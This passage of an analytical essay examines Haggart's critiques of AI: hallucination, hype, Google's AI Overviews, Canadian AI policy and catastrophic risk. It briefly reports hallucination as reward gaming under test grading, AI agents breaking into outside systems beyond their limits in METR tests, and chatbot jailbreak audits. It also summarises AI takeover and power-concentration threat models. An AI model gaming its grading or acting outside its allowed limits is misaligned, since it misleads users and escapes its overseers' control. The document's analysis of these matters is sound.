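This partly supports Haggart, since the errors come from fitting a model to the statistics of language, but it does not show that the errors must last. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and developers can train a model to give that answer more often. Despite its title, the 2023 paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also says that later training reduces hallucination, while making models somewhat less calibrated.

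Kalai and colleagues think the errors survive later training because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer cost a point, the same guess would average −0.90, and a model trained to score well would do better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the grading of the main tests, and doubt that adding a few tests for hallucination would be enough.

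Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation and come close to Haggart's. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, must always continue the text and cannot detect when it lacks the facts. They think better incentives change only the style of the output, so an outside checker has to block false answers. They report that their own checker, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts, prevented every false answer in their tests.

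Their experiment shows that outside checking can work where somebody has already assembled the facts, but not that it is the only method that can work. Having to continue the text does not force a model to invent an answer, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. Earlier research cited by Kalai and colleagues found signals inside models that help predict whether an answer is correct, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model has no trace of its own uncertainty.

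It is unsettled how much hallucination comes from ignorance and how much from bad grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them by experiment. The most plausible position seems to be that some hallucination is unavoidable and that grading adds to it, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) holds.

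Haggart's own examples differ because Google's system was repeating bad sources. Reporters traced the glue to an old joke on Reddit and the rocks to *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. A model more willing to admit ignorance might have repeated them too. The examples do show a failure to evaluate a truth claim. The word "cannot" again goes too far, and "always" is unproven, but Haggart was right to expect errors to continue, as the election tests of autumn 2026 confirm.

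### Capable and oversold

AI is in a bubble if investors pay more for AI companies than those companies will ever earn back, and this can happen even if the technology works. Internet shares collapsed after March 2000, but people went on to use the internet more than ever. Evidence against a bubble would be revenue that grows fast enough to repay the investment, from customers who gain enough to keep paying.

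OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected the two companies to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. This revenue makes it hard to argue that few people want the product, but it does not show whether the companies will make the profits investors need.

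The proofs do not settle whether language models are overhyped either. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes the VP ≠ VNP result as interesting mainly to specialists for now, and a theorem does not by itself earn a company revenue.

Proofs also suit AI unusually well because Lean can check them automatically. Much office work has no such test, so somebody has to check the output, as Haggart complained in January 2023. A model can therefore do outstanding mathematics and still save an ordinary business little time.

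The bubble claim therefore remains unsettled. In the same August 2023 article, Haggart and Tusikov credited "more grounded critics" with the view that generative AI could disrupt education, the creative arts and software coding. A technology can have these effects and still lose money for its investors.

Hype is the gap between what people claim and what the evidence supports, and it can widen even as the technology improves, because each real success makes the next rumour easier to believe. Quanta Magazine describes an example from just after the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, people online speculated that Anthropic had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break the encryption that protects much of the internet. On Monday the company announced a far smaller result, an attack on an encryption method that is not widely used. The attack would need a quantum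 computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accused Anthropic of irresponsibly letting the rumours spread.

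## Corporate control and the dispute over which AI risks matter most

The companies that own chatbots could still have too much power over what people know, even if chatbots made no mistakes and investors paid a fair price for them. Haggart makes this complaint about Google in the June 2024 essay. Google had 90 percent of the Canadian search market that April. Haggart calls Google Search "essential infrastructure" and thinks it is a mistake to depend on one company for work that societies used to entrust to public libraries.

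### The case against Google Search

On 14 May 2024 Google announced that generative AI would be central to its search engine. One of the first new features, AI Overviews, shows an answer written by a language model above the usual links. Users soon reported being told to put glue in pizza sauce and that no African country has a name that starts with K. Haggart blames these errors on two faults that Google Search had before it added AI.

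Google earns its money from advertisers, so it has a reason to put paid results ahead of useful ones. It also competes for advertising with the news companies that rely on it for readers. AI answers make this conflict worse because people who read them on Google's page have less reason to visit the news site. Haggart thinks Google designed AI Overviews to have this effect.

Haggart also criticizes dataism, the belief that data need no outside context. He sees it in how Google ranks ordinary search results, based on how many pages link to a page and which ones. He calls this a "popularity contest" and contrasts it with the expert judgment of librarians who choose and catalogue books.

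That is a little unfair to Google's original method, PageRank. PageRank divides each page's score among the pages it links to, so one link from a much-cited page can count for more than dozens from obscure ones. Most links also reflect somebody's judgment that a page is worth reading, much as citations do in academic work. But people also link to jokes and advertisements, and PageRank does not distinguish those links from ones that recommend a page as accurate.

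Advertising gives Google a motive to keep readers on its own page, but it does not explain the glue answer, which only embarrassed the company. Chatbots without advertising also give bad answers. Claude, which carries no advertisements, was wrong or out of date more often than ChatGPT on voting questions in the 2026 election test. Dataism might explain why Google released AI Overviews so carelessly, but so might fear of losing users to ChatGPT, and Haggart offers no evidence that favors one explanation over the other.

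The prediction about lost readers has good support. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits. The summaries probably did not cause the whole difference, since Google shows them more often for questions that a short answer can settle, and some of those users would not have clicked anyway.

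### Haggart's remedies and the American ones

Haggart wants governments to set minimum quality standards for search results, forbid any link between advertising and results, and stop companies from using search data to personalise advertisements. He would also put search companies, and all global platforms, under democratic oversight in each country. Like-minded democracies would coordinate so that the platforms still worked together across borders.

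The advertising rules are the easiest of these to defend, because they address a plain conflict of interest and a regulator could check whether a company obeyed them. A quality standard is harder to defend, because whoever defines a good search result helps decide what counts as knowledge, the power that Haggart and Tusikov consider most important in their book. They would presumably reply that Google already has this power and that an elected government has a better claim to it. But a later government could use the standard against its critics. A narrower rule would avoid much of this danger, for instance one that required Google to publish error rates and show which page supports each statement in an AI answer.

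The US Justice Department won antitrust suits against Google over search and online advertising. Reason's *A New Bipartisan Bill Promises Innovation and Choice. It Will Deliver Neither* (2026) treats these wins as proof that existing law can handle big technology companies. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in September 2025 that Google must share some of its search data with competitors and may not make exclusive distribution deals, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser.

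These remedies may reduce Google's market share, but they do little about the faults Haggart describes. A competitor that also relied on advertising would have the same reason to favour advertisers and keep readers on its own pages. Competition would help most if users could tell which search engine was more accurate and switched to it, but few check accuracy.

### The 2023 consultation

Haggart's remedies need a government willing to write binding rules. In August 2023, he and Tusikov doubted that Ottawa was going about it properly. The federal industry department had apparently begun consulting on generative AI early that month, but the public learned of it only on 11 August. Three days later, the government confirmed that it was holding "a brief consultation" with experts from universities, industry and civil society on a voluntary code for Canadian AI companies. It planned to finish the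 consultation on 14 September.

Haggart and Tusikov argue that a short, unpublicised midsummer consultation will reach hardly anyone except well-funded industry groups, and that officials who pick the participants may leave out important interests. They also object that the government had chosen voluntary regulation before the public had discussed what the problem was. They see this as a habit, because in July 2021 Ottawa had also used midsummer to publish a guide to its plans on online harms, which presented a legislative agenda instead of a range of options.

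Their alternative follows the process behind Brazil's 2014 Internet Bill of Rights. The government would first define the problem and help the public understand how AI works, where its data come from and how reliable it is. It would propose specific policies only after hearing what people thought of the benefits and risks. AI companies would not have the main role in shaping the rules.

This shows that the consultation could easily favour industry, but not that it did. Academics and civil society groups were also on the list, and Haggart and Tusikov do not identify any provision that a company won. The timing does support their argument, since the government published its code on 27 September 2023, thirteen days after the consultation was due to close, which left little time to reconsider anything. Brazil's process, which ran from 2009 to 2014, had the opposite problem of being too slow.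 A Canadian process of the same length, begun in August 2023, would last until 2028.

### What followed in Ottawa

The government had presented the voluntary code as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27. The bill died when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025, leaving the code in place without the law meant to replace it.

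Ottawa tried again that autumn with a "30-day national sprint". The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy Task Force* page lists members from industry, academia and civil society, who were to consult their networks and make recommendations. *Carney's haste may make bad AI policy* (Patriquin, 2025) reports that some of them thought 30 days was too short. The process was almost as rushed as the one in 2023, but it was far more open. Anyone could comment, and more than 11,000 responses came in (Digital Journal, *Ottawa asked for AI strategy input. It got more than 11,000 responses*).

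Tusikov and Haggart wrote in Policy Options that November that no 30-day sprint could deliver sound ideas in the public interest. They worried more about dependence on the United States, which they describe as becoming an authoritarian country whose technology companies must serve the president's agenda. They point to a C$240 million deal with Cohere, a Toronto AI company that relies on the American firm CoreWeave to run its new data centre in Ontario. Separately, they argue that Cohere has a conflict of interest, because it will help identify where the public service should use AI while selling AI to it.

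This kind of dependence is easy to document. Tech Policy Press' *A Tech Antimonopoly and Accountability Agenda for Canada* reports that the federal government and nearly half of Canadian businesses depend on cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Any claim about how far Washington would use that dependence against Canada is a political forecast. Tusikov and Haggart's best evidence for theirs is a Microsoft executive's admission to the French Senate that American companies would follow American demands regardless of other countries' laws.

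Canada's national AI strategy came out on 4 June 2026 and has six pillars, according to *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, a summary by the law firm Blakes. The first two examples in the minister's message that opens the government's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* are a cardiologist's tool for diagnosing heart murmurs in newborns and a company that maps farmers' soil. The minister uses them to show that AI improves people's lives, whereas Haggart and Tusikov had used heartbeats and soil sensors in their book to ask who controls the data and who profits from it.

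The strategy relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as certification schemes and standards, as the political scientist Blair Attard-Frost explains in *Canada Finally Has a National AI Strategy. Experts Hate It* (The Walrus, 2026). Attard-Frost notes that the failed AI act, despite its flaws, had set clear requirements for companies and made some disclosure mandatory. Haggart and Tusikov's 2023 complaint still applies almost word for word on this point.

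### Whether companies can police themselves

Six days after the strategy, the government tabled Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It is the first Canadian bill to impose direct safety duties on chatbots, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*. The bill's central idea is a "duty to act responsibly", under which companies choose their own safety measures and a regulator judges them afterwards.

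In *Canada's Bill C-63*, Haggart (2024) criticised the same duty in an earlier bill, arguing that it works only when the product itself does no harm. In Policy Options in July 2026, Tusikov and Haggart illustrate this with daycares and tobacco companies. A daycare can be expected to take the duty seriously, but a tobacco company cannot, because its business is selling something dangerous. They put social media companies in the same class as tobacco companies, because platforms earn more when people stay longer, whatever keeps them there. They propose that the regulator limit the data platforms collect and push them towards subscriptions, or towards advertisements based on what a user is looking at rather than who the user is. Haggart proposed a similar remedy for Google.

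The comparison with tobacco is weaker for chatbots, because every cigarette is harmful but these companies had made different choices about the same danger. The Centre put four chatbots through long conversations designed to draw out harmful material, and about a third of the attacks succeeded. In one test, Gemini supplied the material, Claude refused every version of the request, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation and ChatGPT fell in between. The results count against leaving safety to each company, as Tusikov and Haggart say, but they also suggest that a binding rule could work without changing how the companies earn their money.

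In *Regulator First, Rules Later*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) criticizes the bill on different grounds, writing that it leaves roughly 50 key decisions to the cabinet and to a commission that does not exist yet. Debate at second reading began only on 21 October 2026. Tusikov and Haggart want a regulator strong enough to redesign a platform's algorithms, so they have particular reason to want its powers spelled out in the law.

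### What Haggart says about catastrophe

A contributor to *The Walrus* points out that, according to the national strategy, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Haggart has written almost nothing about that fear. The consultation essay, the Google essay and the two *Policy Options* essays never mention human extinction or a loss of control over AI. He comes closest in the consultation essay, where he and Tusikov contrast engineers who claim a new form of intelligence with "more grounded critics".

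That passage ranks two descriptions of the technology and does not address catastrophe. An engineer could believe the technology is a new intelligence and still think it perfectly safe. It is reasonable to infer, though not certain, that Haggart considers corporate power the more urgent problem, since the essays return to it constantly and Haggart denies that language models are intelligent at all. But that denial is a poor reason to ignore catastrophe now that the same kind of model has proved VP ≠ VNP.

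In April 2023 Fenwick McKelvey, a communication scholar at Concordia University in Montreal, wrote in The Conversation against an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. McKelvey objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds" in the letter and said ChatGPT is "obviously not a path to superintelligence". He argued that the letter overlooked existing problems, such as the use of copyrighted text and personal data for training, and drew attention away from two Canadian letters by artists and civil liberties groups. He also feared that alarm would hurry the AI act through Parliament without proper consultation, which would benefit the few firms that already lead the field.

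McKelvey calls the letter's outlook "longtermism", which he defines as the belief that AI threatens humanity's future. The word usually means the moral view that people today should give great weight to the distant future. Someone can fear a disaster within ten years without holding any view about distant generations, so an argument against longtermism does not show that the fear is unfounded.

His political forecast was also wrong, as the AI act died instead of being rushed into law. Snyder reported in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity* in June 2023 that some Canadian AI executives expected the opposite, that apocalyptic warnings would slow the rules down. One of them, Nicole Janssen of AltaML, found the warnings "outlandish". The same warnings could hardly both rush a law and delay it, and neither side had much evidence for its guess.

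*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) ranks the risks more carefully. It puts job losses and concentrated power on a first level, as observable risks, and misaligned superintelligence on a second, as a speculative one. These levels reflect how well people can document each risk today, but a risk's importance also depends on how much damage it would do. People insure against house fires, though a rise in the heating bill is more certain, because a fire would be far more destructive.

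Loss of control is no longer purely speculative. In 2026, AI agents broke into real outside systems during tests, as the independent evaluator METR described in its August report on OpenAI's agents. These break-ins were far from the global disaster some people fear, but they showed that capable systems can act outside the limits their developers meant to set, which is one step such a disaster would require.

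### Concentrated power as a catastrophe

Some of the people most worried about catastrophe share Haggart's concern about power. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists AI systems seizing power as its top problem, and in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* it puts the control of AI by a tiny group of people among the most pressing problems in the world. Its argument runs roughly like this:

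1. AI takes over much human work, so income shifts from workers to the owners of capital.
2. A small group with the best AI systems can then do what used to take many thousands of cooperative employees.
3. If AI also speeds up AI research, one developer may get so far ahead that competitors never catch up.
4. That group can use its position to seize institutions, to outspend them, or to control the information that everybody else relies on.

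The last of these routes is close to Haggart's own subject. 80,000 Hours imagines two companies whose AI systems draft government proposals, evaluate them and filter the news, until by 2035 hardly anyone can find out how much power the companies have. Such companies would have something close to unlimited structural power over knowledge, in Susan Strange's sense, though 80,000 Hours admits that competition might keep power spread out. Haggart and 80,000 Hours disagree mainly about how capable AI is. The scenario depends on systems that can replace most workers, and Haggart doubts that language models can reason.

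A catastrophe might not need such powerful systems. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a goal without limit. Bales claims that AI will cause several separate harms, that these will make one another much worse, and that together they could destroy humanity's long-term prospects. The harms include disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lower wages. For example, an attack on a power grid would be harder to manage in a country where disinformation had already destroyed trust in official announcements.

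Bales sets out only to show that such a crisis is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves aside the ways AI might help, such as by strengthening cyber defence. The argument depends mostly on the third claim. Societies have survived many combinations of serious harms, so a further argument is needed to show that a terrible decade would lead to the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Still, the model removes the neat division between present harms and future catastrophe, since anyone who accepted it would try to prevent the catastrophe by reducing present harms.

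### Attention and rules

Critics of catastrophic warnings often say that the warnings distract from present harms, or even that companies want them to. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* compares AI executives with tobacco executives, though it says the AI executives probably never agreed on a secret plan. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. They reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about immediate harms.

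Legislators' time and research budgets are limited, even if worrying about one AI risk may not make people worry less about another. This is why Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers should focus mostly on urgent risks, while accepting that more capable systems will require safety measures. It also notes that governments had already turned away from existential risk by the Paris summit of February 2025. If warnings of catastrophe had been holding back rules on present harms, Canada should have made quick progress after that. Instead, it published a largely voluntary strategy sixteen months later. Canada is only one case, but a government's reluctance to regulate powerful companies seems a more likely obstacle than fear of extinction.

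Both camps reject that reluctance. In October 2026 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues asked for models capable of hacking to be cut off from the internet by default, according to Kervin (2026), in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*. Like Tusikov and Haggart, they want a fixed limit in place of each company's own judgment. How far the two concerns support the same rules depends on the rule:

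| Rule | Effect on corporate power | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Ends self-policing, but large firms can afford it more easily than small ones | Can reveal dangerous abilities early |
| No internet access by default for models that can hack | Little | Limits the damage a model can do |
| No link between advertising and search results | Removes a conflict of interest | None |
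| A single, closely guarded national AI project | Puts enormous power in a few hands | Could reduce racing between developers |

The two concerns conflict in the last row. 80,000 Hours lists, among the arguments against its own position, that concentrating power might reduce other risks from AI. Someone who mainly fears a runaway system may accept a single well-guarded project because it seems safer. Haggart's essays give a strong reason to reject it, because whoever ran the project would also control much of what everyone else could know about it.
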